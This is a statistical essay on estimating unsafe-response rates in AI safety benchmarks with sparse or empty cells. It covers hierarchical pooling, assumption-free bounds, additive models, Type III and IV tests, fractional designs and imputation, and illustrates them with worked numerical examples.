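Suppose a model is unsafe on 1% of plain English prompts from typical users. A malicious user multiplies the odds of an unsafe response by 4, a persuasive style by 3 and Hindi by 2. If these factors don't interact, the expected unsafe rate for persuasive Hindi prompts from malicious users is 19.5%. If this expected rate counts as much as 50 prompts, a cell with 2 unsafe responses in 5 gets an estimate of 21.4%. The same result in the plain English cell gives 4.5%. The beta-binomial model in the previous example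 would give both cells 7.3%.

A hierarchical model can also account for clustering by including terms for fragments and templates. It will predict a rate for a cell with no data, but only from the assumed pattern.

Partial pooling gives weak estimates of variation when a factor has few levels. Two personas provide almost no evidence of how much personas differ in general, so analysts usually estimate the difference between them without pooling. The case for pooling is much stronger with ten styles or forty hazard categories.

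### How much work the prior does

Longjohn, Gopalan and Casleton (2024), in *Statistical Uncertainty Quantification for Aggregate Performance Metrics in Machine Learning Benchmarks*, applied a beta-binomial model to tests that combine several tasks. Their simulated example has two systems, A and B, and three tasks with 200, 10,000 and 20,000 questions. The systems have the same true accuracy on the two larger tasks, but on the smallest task A's is 50% and B's is 52.5%. In the simulated data, A answers 100 of the 200 questions correctly and B answers 115.

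Resampling the questions gave a 95% interval of −5.9 to +1.0 points for A's average accuracy minus B's. The beta-binomial model gave −2.1 to −0.3, which excludes zero and correctly favours B. But most of this improvement comes from the prior. Longjohn and colleagues gave each system a prior with as much weight as about 4,000 questions, centred on 50% for A and 52.5% for B. If both systems had answered 100 of the 200 questions correctly, the same priors would still have put B ahead by about 1.2 points, with an interval that excludes zero. The example shows how to use solid earlier evidence about a system, but it doesn't show that pooling can discover such a difference.

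They also analysed 16 image models on 19 tasks, using a much weaker prior and simulated responses that matched the published accuracies. Pooling and resampling gave the leading model the same average accuracy, 68.0%, with nearly identical intervals. Even the smallest task had 711 test images, so there was little need to borrow information from the other tasks.

*HiBayES* (Luettgau, Coppock and colleagues, 2025) presents the UK AI Security Institute's software package for hierarchical models of this kind, and recommends it especially for evaluations with fewer than 20 data points. Its first worked example has many more. It compares Claude 3.5 Sonnet's accuracy on 1,257 coding questions, 47% (95% interval 44% to 49%), with its accuracy on 6,768 reasoning questions, 84% (83% to 85%). Luettgau and colleagues object that the conventional standard errors are much narrower than these intervals,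 but a standard error is not a 95% interval. Converting the standard error for coding into a 95% interval gives 44% to 50%, almost the same as the hierarchical result.

The hierarchical model estimates overall performance as midway between the two domain scores, while pooling all the answers would give about 78%. Luettgau and colleagues call the pooled figure an overestimate. It is better described as an estimate of a different quantity, since an evaluator can also get the midpoint by averaging the two scores.

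The prior would matter much more in cells with few prompts. Luettgau and colleagues' prior for the standard deviation between domains puts about 95% of its weight below 0.2 on the log-odds scale. Their two domains turned out to differ by 1.8, but they had thousands of answers, which easily overrode the prior. For unsafe rates, a standard deviation of σ around a mean rate p carries roughly as much information as 1/[σ²p(1 − p)] prompts, so a value of 0.1 around a mean of 4% is equivalent to about 2,600 prompts. With that prior, the cell with 2 unsafe responses in 5 would get an estimate of 4.1%. Luettgau and colleagues advise analysts to simulate data from their priors before fitting a model, and a harm benchmark would need its own simulation.

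They treat two results as equivalent if the narrower interval lies entirely inside the wider one, which is risky for cells with few prompts. An interval of 0% to 26% from ten prompts contains almost any precise interval for a low rate, so a barely tested cell would count as equivalent to a well-tested safe one under this rule. Showing that two rates are equivalent requires both intervals to be narrow compared with a difference that would matter.

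Other work does test hierarchical models with little data. *Why Hierarchical Structure Matters for Uncertainty Quantification in Agentic AI Evaluation*, presented at the machine learning conference ICML in 2026, compares four methods on question-answering and agent benchmarks, including a hierarchical model and a cluster bootstrap, which resamples whole groups of related results. In the agent benchmark, the estimated effect of extra reasoning was four times less sensitive to the amount of data under the hierarchical model than under the cluster bootstrap. Stability is useful, but a strong prior will also keep a wrong estimate stable.

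Keller and colleagues checked accuracy as well as stability, using simulated data and 22 language models on three benchmarks. Their hierarchical models gave estimates of generalized accuracy similar to simple averages, but with narrower intervals. NIST notes that this gain depends on a well-specified model and on additional assumptions, some of which analysts can check. The evidence so far favours hierarchical models for small samples, and even *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026), which presents a toolkit without priors, calls Bayesian methods more principled for them. But these studies measured capability, where scores are often far from zero, and the prior would matter more in a cell with a rate of 1%.

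### When more prompts do not help

A hierarchical model can also show evaluators where to focus their effort. Hardy, Azam and colleagues (*Agent Evaluation Reliability*, 2026) studied leaderboards for AI agents. An agent combines a language model with a scaffold, the software that gives the model tools and carries out its actions. They analysed 22 benchmarks, including nine from the Holistic Agent Leaderboard, which covers 54 models and 13 scaffolds but leaves most combinations untested. For example, its USACO programming test includes 13 models and two scaffolds but only 14 tested pairs, so only one model ran with both scaffolds.

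Hardy and colleagues fitted a hierarchical logistic model with terms for models, tasks, scaffolds and their interactions. They used its variances to calculate reliability, the share of variation in model scores that would persist with other tasks and scaffolds. With n_i tasks and n_a scaffolds, reliability is

V_M / [V_M + V_IM/n_i + V_MA/n_a + V_e/(n_i n_a)].

V_M is the variance between models, V_IM is the variance of the interaction between models and tasks, V_MA is the variance of the interaction between models and scaffolds, and V_e is the remaining variance. Adding tasks reduces every source of error except V_MA/n_a, where n_a is the number of scaffolds. If V_M equals V_MA and there are two scaffolds, reliability can't exceed 0.67 however many tasks the benchmark has.

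The rankings of complete systems had reliabilities of 0.94 to 0.99, but those of the underlying models ranged from 0.15 to 0.84. Adding any number of similar tasks would have raised the reliability of the model rankings by at most about 0.10. Spreading the same number of tasks over nine benchmarks instead of one raised the projected reliability from 0.44 to 0.75. Both projections depend on the fitted variances, and the scaffold effects were estimated from only two or three scaffolds per benchmark.

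The ceiling has the same cause as the one for v0.5's hate prompts. Adding tasks doesn't average out differences between scaffolds, just as adding rewordings doesn't average out differences between fragments. An evaluator whose cell has too few prompts should therefore add new fragments first.

### When pooling hides a dangerous cell

Partial pooling improves estimates on average by treating extreme results as partly luck. But safety evaluators are looking for extreme cells, and pooling distorts those most. Suppose a model's rate is 40% in one cell because its safety training missed that combination, while the other cells average 4%. With five prompts in that cell, the model would typically give two unsafe responses, and the beta-binomial estimate would be 7.3%. If the model kept failing at the same rate, the estimate would reach 20% only after 40 prompts. A developer who saw only the pooled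 table could reasonably conclude that nothing was badly wrong.

This is a serious objection to the prior in the example, which treats a rate of 40% as practically impossible. A prior with a heavier tail allows for occasional extreme cells. For instance, an evaluator might assume that 98% of cells follow the original prior and that the other 2% are equally likely to have any rate from 0 to 100%.

| Unsafe responses | Raw rate | Original prior | Heavier-tailed prior |
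|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 0 in 5 | 0% | 3.6% | 3.7% |
| 2 in 5 | 40% | 7.3% | 12.8% |
| 8 in 20 | 40% | 14.3% | 38.7% |
| 40 in 100 | 40% | 28.0% | 40.2% |

The heavier tail barely changes the estimate for an ordinary cell, and with 20 prompts it lets a dangerous cell stand out. With five prompts, the estimate still depends heavily on the assumed share of unusual cells. Raising that share from 2% to 10% would increase the estimate for a cell with a result of 2 in 5 from 12.8% to 25%.

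Evaluators should publish the raw count and its exact interval beside every pooled estimate. A reader who sees "2 of 5, interval 5% to 85%, pooled estimate 7.3%" can tell that the pooled estimate comes mostly from other cells. A large gap between the raw and pooled rates is also a sign that the cell needs more testing.

Further testing is the best reply to the objection, and it can require relatively few prompts if limited to suspicious cells. Suppose an evaluator writes 20 new prompts for each cell that had two or more unsafe responses in five, and flags the cell if at least four of the new responses are unsafe. If the responses are independent, this test would flag a cell with a 40% unsafe rate 98% of the time and wrongly flag a cell with a 4% rate less than 1% of the time. Testing 20 cells this way would take 400 prompts, compared with 19,200 for all 960 cells in the table. The evaluator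 should judge each cell by the new prompts alone, because choosing cells for their bad results makes the first five responses overstate the unsafe rate.

Evaluators can use software to determine when to stop collecting responses. *Don't Pass@k* (2025) proposes adding samples until each interval reaches a chosen width. Pilditch (2026), in *Knowing When to Stop*, describes a similar tool from the UK AI Security Institute, which cut the number of trials by 57% to 97% in nine tests with little effect on the scores. Its default target is an interval five percentage points wide, which is too wide for most unsafe rates. When the estimated rate is below 1%, a safeguard narrows the target to one percentage point. With exact 97% intervals, a cell with no unsafe responses would reach the first target after about 80 independent prompts and the second after about 420. The nine tests never triggered the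 safeguard because their lowest rate was about 5%, but Pilditch tested it separately.

Evaluators who follow up only on bad results will miss a dangerous cell that looked safe in the first round. With five prompts, a cell with a true unsafe-response rate of 40% has about a one-in-three chance of producing at most one unsafe response. Evaluators therefore need to decide before the run which failures would be worst to miss, and give the cells that test for them enough prompts in the first round.

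## What can be estimated when cells are empty

Five prompts give a poor estimate of a cell's rate, but more prompts improve it. An empty cell gives no estimate, and prompts in other cells can't provide one unless the evaluator assumes something about how the cells are related. The quantities a benchmark can still estimate depend on which cells are empty and what the evaluator is willing to assume.

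### Estimability

A quantity is estimable if the observed cells determine it under the stated model. It is not estimable if two sets of cell rates allowed by the model can agree in every observed cell but give different values for the quantity. *Deconstructing Type III* (LaMotte, 2017) gives an equivalent definition using matrices.

The equal-weight score over three personas is (p_T + p_M + p_V)/3, where p_T, p_M and p_V are the rates of unsafe responses to typical, malicious and vulnerable users. Suppose a model is unsafe on 1% of typical-user prompts and 4% of malicious-user prompts in some hazard category, and the benchmark has no prompts from vulnerable users. The score is 2% if p_V is 1%, and 15% if p_V is 40%. The benchmark's results would look the same in both cases, so they can't be used to estimate the score. Adding more prompts from typical and malicious users wouldn't change that.

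Whether a score can be estimated depends only on which cells are empty, not on how many prompts the others hold. One vulnerable-user prompt would make the score estimable, though far too imprecise to use. In v0.5 every hazard lacks at least one persona, so none of the seven equal-weight scores over three personas can be estimated. The differences between them can't be estimated either. For example, the hate score minus the violent crimes score still includes a third of the difference between their vulnerable-user rates, and nobody has measured either rate.

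### Bounds that need no assumption

A rate can't be lower than 0% or higher than 100%, which already limits the score. With rates of 1% and 4% in two cells and the third empty, the score lies between (1 + 4 + 0)/3 = 1.7% and (1 + 4 + 100)/3 = 35%. More generally, if the empty cells have a total weight of W, then

Σ w_c p_c ≤ S ≤ Σ w_c p_c + W,

where both sums run over the observed cells only. The width of the range is always W, here one third. (Structural empty cells get no weight.)

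The economist Charles Manski proposed this kind of analysis for missing data in 1989. According to *A First Course in Causal Inference* (2023), William Cochran had already tried it on surveys in 1953 but gave it up because the ranges were so often too wide. *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined* (2026) recommends it as a starting point because it gives the most credible conclusions, although they may be weak. Researchers now use it where data are missing by design. In *Counterfactual Evaluation of Peer-Review Assignment Policies* (2023), the missing outcomes are for reviewers who could never have received certain papers, and the researchers fill them in with the lowest and then the highest possible value. *Off-policy evaluation beyond overlap* (2023) does the same for decision rules that would sometimes choose actions missing from the data. This problem is very close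 to that of a target-weighted score that puts weight on an empty cell.

Cochran's complaint about wide bounds applies to benchmarks too. If a model were unsafe on 2% of the vulnerable user's self-harm prompts in v0.5, its vulnerable-user score over all seven hazards could be anywhere from 0.3% to 86%, because the other six cells are empty. Comparisons between hazards have the same problem. Suppose the vulnerable user is missing from two hazards, and the other two users' unsafe rates are 1% and 4% for the first hazard and 1% and 10% for the second. The observed cells contribute two points to the difference between the hazards' three-user averages, but the full difference could be anywhere from −31 to +35 points.

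With 720 typical-user prompts and 1,330 malicious ones, all independent, sampling error widens the 33-point range by only about 0.4 points at each end. More prompts in the observed cells would hardly narrow it.

Assumptions narrow the range much more. *Microeconometrics with Partial Identification* (2020) recommends adding them one at a time and reporting how far each one narrows it, so that readers can see which assumptions the conclusion depends on. The table does this for the example.

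| Assumption about the vulnerable user's rate | Lowest score | Highest score |
|---|---:|---:|
| None | 1.7% | 35% |
| At most 10% | 1.7% | 5.0% |
| At most 10%, and no lower than the typical user's | 2.0% | 5.0% |
| Between the typical and malicious users' rates | 2.0% | 3.0% |

The result depends almost entirely on the 10% cap, so the cap needs a defence. Rates well below 10% in every observed cell offer some support, but the missing cell could be an exception. A small test of that cell is more convincing. If a model gives no unsafe responses to 29 independent, well-chosen prompts, the exact 95% upper limit on its unsafe response rate is 9.8%, which could replace the assumed cap.

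The lower limit in the third row is harder to defend than it looks. Vidgen and colleagues found that models were usually less safe with vulnerable users than with typical ones, but in v0.5 that finding can only apply to self-harm.

### What an additive model buys

An additive model for hazards and personas has the form

p_hj = μ + a_h + b_j,

where μ is an overall level, a_h belongs to the hazard and b_j to the persona. Under this model the gap between two personas is the same in every hazard, so a gap measured in one row applies to all the others.

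Suppose the example concerns hate, and that on self-harm the same model is unsafe with 2% of typical users and 6% of vulnerable ones, a gap of four points. If the factors are additive, the gap is the same for hate, so the missing rate for vulnerable users is 5% and the equal-weight score is 3.3%. The additivity assumption alone narrows the score from a 33-point range to a single number. The estimate also depends on the scale. If the factors are additive in log-odds instead, the missing rate is 3.1% and the score is 2.7%.

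When there are many hazards and personas, a graph can show whether the filled cells are enough to estimate the differences among them. Hazards are points in one column and personas are points in another, with a line joining a hazard to a persona if their cell is filled. If every point can be reached from every other along these lines, the graph is connected, and every difference between personas and every difference between hazards can be estimated under additivity.

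*Optimal Estimation of Two-Way Effects under Limited Mobility* (2025) proves this by following a path. In v0.5, one path from the malicious user to the vulnerable user goes through hate, the typical user and self-harm. Adding and subtracting the cell rates along it gives

(p_hate,M − p_hate,T) + (p_self-harm,T − p_self-harm,V) = b_M − b_V.

The hate terms cancel in the first bracket and the self-harm terms cancel in the second, which leaves the difference between the two personas. Any path works the same way because it enters and leaves each intermediate point once.

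A connected graph also makes every cell rate estimable, including the rates of empty cells, as *Empirical Bayes Estimates for a 2-Way Cross-Classified Additive Model* (2016) points out. *Using graphs to find the best block designs* (2011) gives a general rule for connected designs: a combination of effects is estimable whenever the coefficients on the two factors have the same total. This rule covers cell rates, where both totals are one because each rate combines one hazard effect and one persona effect, and differences between two personas, where both totals are zero.

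Longer paths give less precise estimates, because the sampling variance of every cell on the path adds to the variance of the estimate. The path from malicious to vulnerable users has to pass through both self-harm cells. With rates of 2% and 6%, those two cells alone contribute a standard error of about 0.9 percentage points if the prompts are independent, however many hate prompts the benchmark contains.

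### Additivity in v0.5

The v0.5 table has 14 filled cells. An additive model for it has nine parameters: one for the overall level, six for differences among the seven hazards and two for differences among the three personas. That leaves 14 − 9 = 5 degrees of freedom, so the data could depart from the model in five independent ways.

All five concern whether the gap between typical and malicious users is the same across the six hazards that have both, as additivity requires. Six gaps can differ from one another in five independent ways. The self-harm row adds two cells but also two parameters, one for the hazard and one for the vulnerable user, so the model can always match those cells exactly, whatever their rates.

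The vulnerable user persona appears in only one hazard in v0.5, so no result in that version could be evidence against applying the persona's gap to other hazards. A model could pass the test of additivity perfectly and still be far less safe with a vulnerable user who asks about weapons. There is slightly more basis for estimating the empty cell for malicious users under self-harm. If the gap between malicious and typical users were the same in six hazards, we could reasonably, though not with certainty, expect the same gap in a seventh.

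The test would probably fail on the percentage-point scale anyway. The reference model for indiscriminate weapons gave unsafe responses to 0.3% of the prompts in that row. Malicious users supply 69% of those prompts, so their unsafe rate can be at most 0.44%, and it can exceed the typical users' rate by at most 0.44 percentage points. Additivity would require an equally small gap in every other hazard. Log-odds are a more plausible scale for rates this low, but a filled cell with no unsafe responses has no finite log-odds, so a line in the drawing may contribute less than it seems to.

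Adding the 13 interaction types as a third factor doesn't help estimate vulnerable users' rates outside self-harm, because those cells are still empty. The table then has 182 filled cells, which leaves 161 degrees of freedom after fitting an additive model with 21 parameters. Twelve of these compare how vulnerable and typical users' rates change with the type of interaction, but all twelve come from self-harm.

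Filling the empty cell for weapons prompts from vulnerable users would add a sixth degree of freedom, which would compare that persona's gap across two hazards. Filling the cell for self-harm prompts from malicious users would also add a sixth, but it would test the malicious user's gap, which the existing cells already test.

### When the graph falls apart

If the graph is not connected, additivity can't rescue every comparison. In this invented benchmark, the Hindi prompts cover only hate, and no other language does:

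| | Violent crimes | Fraud | Hate |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| English | 1% | 2% | empty |
| French | 2% | 3% | empty |
| Hindi | empty | empty | 6% |

English and French both have prompts about violent crimes and fraud. The only Hindi prompts are about hate, and no other language has hate prompts. French is one point worse than English on both shared hazards, so those four cells fit an additive model. The 6% rate for hate in Hindi could mean that the AI model handles Hindi badly, or that it handles hate badly in any language. Raising the Hindi term by any amount and lowering the hate term by the same amount leaves every observed rate unchanged, so no analysis of these rates can tell the two explanations apart.

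Adding either English hate prompts or Hindi fraud prompts would join the two pieces. MLCommons's Hindi study avoided the problem, at least in its design, because it covered hate and sex-related crimes, which the English benchmark also covers. The combined table has 14 filled cells and 13 parameters, which leaves one degree of freedom for testing whether the gap between the languages is the same for both hazards.

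SAS's *The Four Types of Estimable Functions* contains a table with the same pattern of gaps. In the hypotheses SAS builds for that table, the third level of each factor gets a coefficient of zero. A test labelled "language" would therefore compare English with French and leave out Hindi. A reader who saw only the label and the result would have no reason to suspect the omission.

### What the software tests

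When every cell is filled, a Type III test compares equal-weight averages. When cells are empty, some of those averages cannot be estimated, and the program tests different hypotheses but still labels the test Type III. TIBCO describes these hypotheses as complicated functions of the pattern of missing cells and says they ordinarily have no useful meaning.

LaMotte works through a three-by-three table with the first cell of the first row empty. The program still compares the second and third rows in the usual way, but it compares the first row with the other two over only the second and third columns. That comparison is sensible, but it is not the one described by its label.

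Emptying the whole diagonal has stranger effects. The table shows such a case, with invented rates.

| | Malicious user | Typical user | Vulnerable user |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Hate | empty | 2% | 2% |
| Fraud | 2% | empty | 2% |
| Weapons | 8% | 2% | empty |

Every observed rate for hate and fraud is 2%. Yet with the coefficients that SAS publishes for this pattern, the part of the Type III test that compares hate with fraud is

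(p_H,T + 2p_H,V)/3 − (p_F,M + 2p_F,V)/3 + (p_W,M − p_W,T)/3,

with H, F and W for the hazards. The first two terms cancel and the third is two points, so the test finds hate two points worse than fraud because of how the model responds to questions about weapons.

The third term is needed because the hate row has no malicious users and the fraud row has no typical ones. A fair comparison of the two has to adjust for the gap between those personas, which can be estimated only from the weapons row. The formula gives the true difference only if hazard and persona don't interact, but a Type III analysis is meant for models that include that interaction.

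The degrees of freedom of a Type III test don't show whether the effect it is named after is estimable. LaMotte proves that they equal those of the corresponding Type II test either way. For v0.5, a program would report a test of hazard with six degrees of freedom, as it would for a full table, even though no comparison of hazards averaged over the three personas is estimable.

SAS offers Type IV tests for tables with empty cells. A Type IV hypothesis spreads the weight of each level evenly over the cells that the levels have in common. In the diagonal example, any two hazards share exactly one persona, so each comparison uses only two cells. For three hazards, the program makes two comparisons, one between each of the first two hazards and the last on the list. SAS warns that the hypotheses may not be unique, and TIBCO adds that they can change when someone reorders the levels.

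Renaming a hazard can reverse the result. Suppose the program sorts hazards alphabetically, which puts weapons last. It compares hate with weapons for typical users, where both rates are 2%, and fraud with weapons for malicious users, where the rates are 2% and 8%, so it finds a difference between hazards. If someone renames weapons "CBRNE", the abbreviation that v0.5 uses for chemical, biological and similar weapons, hate comes last. The program then compares CBRNE with hate for typical users and fraud with hate for vulnerable users. All four rates are 2%, so it finds no difference. Yandell's *Practical Data Analysis for Designed Experiments* warns about this dependence on labels.

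Experts also make mistakes in this area. *Missing data in two-way analysis of variance* (1990) corrects a regression method that its authors had published two years earlier. They had applied the method beyond its scope and got the wrong test statistics in their worked example.

### Planned comparisons

The statisticians George Milliken and Dallas Johnson have been persistent critics of these tests. LaMotte quotes their 1984 judgment that, with empty cells, Type III hypotheses are "the worst hypotheses to consider" because nobody can interpret them reasonably. In a passage that TIBCO quotes, they also doubted that an experimenter would care about many, if any, of the Type IV hypotheses. They write that combinations mostly go missing by chance, and that experimenters who control the design should take extreme care to observe every combination.

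When it is too late for that, they recommend planned comparisons among the means of the observed cells, according to TIBCO's *GLM Unique Features*. The analyst decides which questions matter, writes each one as a difference between named cells, and tests only those differences. For v0.5, the list might include the gap between malicious and typical users in each of six hazards, the gap between vulnerable and typical users for self-harm, and the differences among all seven hazards for typical users. The six hazards with both typical and malicious users form a complete table, so their averages over those two personas can be compared without assuming anything about interactions. Yandell suggests picking out complete blocks like this one and checking that different blocks give similar answers.

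Planning the comparisons matters because 14 cells make 91 pairs. If the model's true rate were the same in every cell, testing every pair at the usual 5% level would produce between four and five false differences on average.

LaMotte partly defends Type III tests. They always test the estimable part of an effect, and the additional comparisons they include may turn up something interesting. In the diagonal case, the six observed cells differ in five independent ways, and only one of these belongs to a conventional effect, so an analyst who looked only at that one would ignore most of the data. This is a fair argument for using Type III tests in exploration. For testing a particular main effect, though, LaMotte recommends testing its estimable part and stating that the test has no power to detect the rest.

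Ronald Hocking's method, which TIBCO calls Type VI, builds the same restraint into the software. It tests as much of the original hypothesis as the observed cells allow, and reports zero degrees of freedom when they allow no test at all. This is the right behaviour for a harm benchmark, because readers are more likely to question a blank in a table of results than a number with a misleading label.

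### Gaps left on purpose

Engineers often leave cells empty deliberately. To learn how seven two-level settings affect a product, they would need to test 128 combinations to cover them all. A fractional factorial design tests only a carefully chosen subset, but this causes aliasing, which means that two effects become impossible to tell apart.

The smallest useful case has three factors with two levels each. The table divides the eight cells into two halves and gives invented rates for two different models.

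| User | Language | Style | Half | Model 1 | Model 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---:|---:|
| Typical | English | Plain | B | 1% | 1% |
| Typical | English | Persuasive | A | 1% | 1% |
| Typical | Hindi | Plain | A | 1% | 1% |
| Typical | Hindi | Persuasive | B | 5% | 1% |
| Malicious | English | Plain | A | 1% | 1% |
| Malicious | English | Persuasive | B | 1% | 1% |
| Malicious | Hindi | Plain | B | 1% | 1% |
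| Malicious | Hindi | Persuasive | A | 5% | 41% |

Each half looks complete in a table of any two factors. Half A, for instance, has malicious users in both languages and both styles, and persuasive prompts in both languages. The gaps appear only in the three-way table, so a benchmark that publishes only two-way tables could have half its cells empty without anyone noticing.

Model 1 treats the two kinds of user identically. Its weakness is persuasive Hindi, whoever writes it. But in half A the malicious user's average is 3% and the typical user's is 1%, so malicious users appear to be two points worse. In half B they appear to be two points better. What each half estimates is

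persona effect ± interaction of language and style,

with a plus sign in half A and a minus sign in half B. The interaction here is half the amount by which the effect of a persuasive style differs between Hindi and English, which is (4 − 0)/2, or two points. The other main effects have the same problem. Language is mixed with the interaction of persona and style, and style with that of persona and language. More prompts in the same four cells would only measure the mixture more precisely.

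Yandell advises resolving such ambiguities with further experiments, and reconsidering the design if several interactions are likely. Testing a larger fraction of the cells can also avoid the worst ambiguities. With seven two-level factors, a suitable set of 16 cells keeps every main effect separate from every two-factor interaction, although some of those interactions remain mixed with one another.

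Designers can also decide in advance which interactions they need to estimate. *Construction of Blocked Factorial Designs to Estimate Main Effects* (2019) deals with a related problem, experiments that have to run in small batches, where differences between batches can hide an interaction. The designer draws a graph with a point for each factor and a line for each interaction that must stay estimable, then looks for a design whose own graph includes all those lines. In an example with six factors, the designers required five of the 15 possible two-factor interactions and found a design that could estimate those and six more. Benchmark designers could draw this kind of graph before writing any prompts. If they expect safety training to be weaker in some languages, they would include the lines from language to persona and from language to style.

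#### Whether a benchmark should use one

Fractional designs suit cases where each combination is expensive to set up, as when a factory has to stop a machine to change its settings. Most of a benchmark's costs depend on the number of prompts, not the number of cells. With 12,800 prompts and seven two-level factors, 100 prompts in each of 128 cells estimate the main effects about as precisely as 800 prompts in each of 16 cells, and without aliasing. A fractional design is worth using only when each additional cell has a fixed cost, such as finding and training people who can write convincing prompts for one hazard in one language. Even then, it works best as a first round to identify which factors matter enough to include in a fuller table.

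SORRY-Bench's pattern of empty cells is more restrictive than that of a well-chosen fractional factorial design. In a table that crosses its languages with its styles, only one row and one column are filled. These cells link all the languages and styles, so every difference can be estimated if the effects are additive. But the additive model has as many parameters as there are filled cells, so it fits any results exactly, and no result could show that additivity is wrong.

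Any such design fails on Model 2, which is unsafe 41% of the time with malicious users who write persuasively in Hindi and 1% of the time in every other cell. An evaluator who ran half B would see four rates of 1% and conclude that nothing was wrong. Half A includes the dangerous cell, but each of the three factors would appear to raise the rate by 20 points. An additive model fitted to half A would predict 21% for malicious users writing plain Hindi, where the true rate is 1%. It would also predict −19% for typical users writing plain English, an impossible value that would at least alert a careful analyst.

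Harm of this kind is a realistic concern because the danger of a prompt often lies in a combination of features. Vidgen and colleagues give the example of someone asking what games 15-year-old boys like, which is innocent from a parent buying a present but alarming from a predator. They excluded such prompts from v0.5 because a single message doesn't reveal the context. They also acknowledge that assigning each prompt to one hazard made them miss some important combinations. For example, much of the danger from chemical, biological and nuclear weapons comes from terrorists, but v0.5 has no terrorism-related prompts in its weapons category, and even precise estimates of the main effects would not reveal how a model responds to such prompts.

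## Filling in missing cells

An evaluator who wants a score for every hazard must decide how to handle the empty cells. The usual options are to leave them out of the average, substitute an average of other cells, predict their rates with a statistical model, or write new prompts. Each option involves an assumption about an unmeasured rate.

Suppose a model is unsafe on 1% of typical-user prompts and 4% of malicious-user prompts in hazard A. In hazard B, it is unsafe on 10% of typical-user prompts, and the benchmark has no malicious-user prompts. The table shows how the first three options affect hazard B's equal-weight score.

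| Treatment of the empty cell | Assumption | Malicious rate in B | Equal-weight score for B |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| Drop it | Within B, malicious users get the same rate as typical ones | 10% (implied) | 10.0% |
| Use the malicious user's average over other hazards | Hazard makes no difference for malicious users | 4% | 7.0% |
| Predict it, additive in percentage points | Malicious users add 3 points in every hazard | 13% | 11.5% |
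| Predict it, additive in log-odds | Malicious users multiply the odds by 4.125 in every hazard | 31% | 20.7% |

### Dropping and averaging

Dropping the cell changes the estimand. Hazard B's score of 10% covers only typical users, while hazard A's score of 2.5% covers both kinds of user, and readers can't tell this from the scores. Dropping the cell can also reverse a comparison. If B's score were 2%, B would look safer than A, although the model would fail typical users twice as often in B as in A. Dropping malicious users from both hazards avoids this, provided the scores are labeled as covering only typical users.

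Himmi, Irurozki and colleagues (2023) note in *Towards More Robust NLP System Evaluation* that when researchers compare language systems and some have no score on a task, they commonly leave out the task or those systems, which can bias the results.

Filling the missing cell with the row average gives the same score as dropping it, because hazard B has only one observed cell, at 10%. Using the column average of 4% is worse, because it implies that in hazard B the model is safer with malicious users than with typical ones, the opposite of the pattern in hazard A.

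### Why the scale matters

An additive model predicts a missing cell from both its row and its column. In percentage points, the gap between the two users in hazard A is 4 − 1 = 3, so the predicted rate for malicious users in hazard B is 10 + 3 = 13%. On the log-odds scale, adding the gap means multiplying the odds. The odds of an unsafe response in hazard A are 1/99 for typical users and 4/96 for malicious ones, a ratio of 4.125. In hazard B the odds for typical users are 10/90, and multiplying them by 4.125 gives 0.458, or a rate of 0.458/1.458 = 31%.

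The observed cells aren't enough to choose between 13% and 31%. Both models fit the three observed rates perfectly because each has three parameters (an overall level, a hazard difference and a persona difference). Adding more prompts to those cells wouldn't change this. Other scales are also possible. For example, if malicious users multiplied the rate itself by four, the missing rate would be 40%.

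The predictions are so far apart because hazard B's typical-user rate is ten times hazard A's. If hazard B's rate were 1.5%, the two models would predict 4.5% and 5.9%, a difference few readers would care about. An evaluator should therefore be most suspicious of a filled-in value when its row looks very different from the rows used to predict it.

If one of the two predictions is correct, just 50 independent prompts from malicious users in hazard B would be enough to identify it about 95% of the time, using a cutoff at 11 unsafe responses.

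### Multiple imputation

Statisticians call a filled-in value an imputation. Once 13% is in the table, it looks like every other rate, and software will treat it like the others. If hazard B has 720 typical-user prompts, all independent, and the analyst treats the 13% as known, the equal-weight score is 11.5% with a standard error of 0.56 points. The 95% interval, about 10.4% to 12.6%, excludes 20.7%, a score that the same data support equally well.

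Donald Rubin proposed multiple imputation in the 1970s to correct this. Instead of one value, the analyst draws several from the range of plausible ones and makes a complete table with each. The final score is the average of the scores from these tables. Its variance is

T = W + (1 + 1/m)B,

where m is the number of completed tables, W is the average sampling variance of the score within a table, and B is the variance of the scores between tables. A single imputation leaves out B, which is the part that comes from not knowing the missing value.

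Suppose the analyst draws six values for the empty cell, three from each additive model: 12%, 13%, 14%, 23%, 31% and 40%. The six resulting scores range from 11% to 25% and average 16.1%. W is 0.3 and B is 32.5 in squared percentage points, so T is 0.3 + (7/6) × 32.5, or about 38. The standard error is therefore 6.2 points, eleven times the standard error from the single imputation.

Most of this uncertainty is about which model to use, so an analyst who draws from only one model will miss it. If hazard A had 720 typical and 1,330 malicious prompts, draws that assume additivity in percentage points would cluster around 13% with a standard deviation of about 1.3 points, and almost none would reach 31%. Drawing equally from two models is also a judgement, and the true rate could lie outside the range of both. Comparing the draws with the bounds that need no assumption shows how much of the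 precision comes from the models.

Himmi and colleagues apply a related idea to rankings. If a task has scores for two systems but not a third, three complete rankings keep the first two in order, with the third system at the top, in the middle or at the bottom. Their method averages all such rankings with equal weight, then combines the tasks. This avoids inventing a score, but it assumes that an untested system is equally likely to hold any position. With nine tested systems and one untested, the untested one gets an average position of 5.5 out of ten, so a developer would benefit from withholding a very poor result.

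### Learning from other models

Benchmarks usually test many models, so other models' results may help predict a model's missing rate. The results form a matrix with a row for each AI model and a column for each cell of the benchmark. Suppose one model has rates of 1% and 4% in two columns, and a second has 2% and 8%. A third has 3% in the first column and no result in the second. If every row is a multiple of every other, the missing rate is 12%. Such a matrix has rank one. Low-rank matrix completion assumes that the sum of a few rank-one matrices explains nearly all the scores.

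Zeng and Papailiopoulos (2026), in *You Don't Need to Run Every Eval*, applied it to public results for 84 models on 133 benchmarks. Only 2,604 of the 11,172 combinations had a score. Their method, BenchPress, converts percentages to log-odds, standardises each benchmark and fits

x_mb = μ + a_m + c_b + u_m1 v_b1 + u_m2 v_b2

for model m and benchmark b. The first three terms are an additive model. The other two allow interactions, but only of a restricted kind, in which two numbers for each model multiply two numbers for each benchmark. The program holds the benchmarks' numbers fixed while it estimates the models', then swaps, and repeats until the estimates settle.

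To test the method, Zeng and Papailiopoulos hid half of each model's known scores at random and predicted them from the rest. The median error was 4.6 points, compared with about 10 when they used the benchmark's average as the prediction. On an updated matrix from August 2026, the median error was 4.4 points. In the validation data used to choose the method, the median error was 5.2 points with log-odds and 6.0 with raw percentages. This mildly supports using log-odds by default, though the evidence comes mainly from capability tests, where many scores are far from zero.

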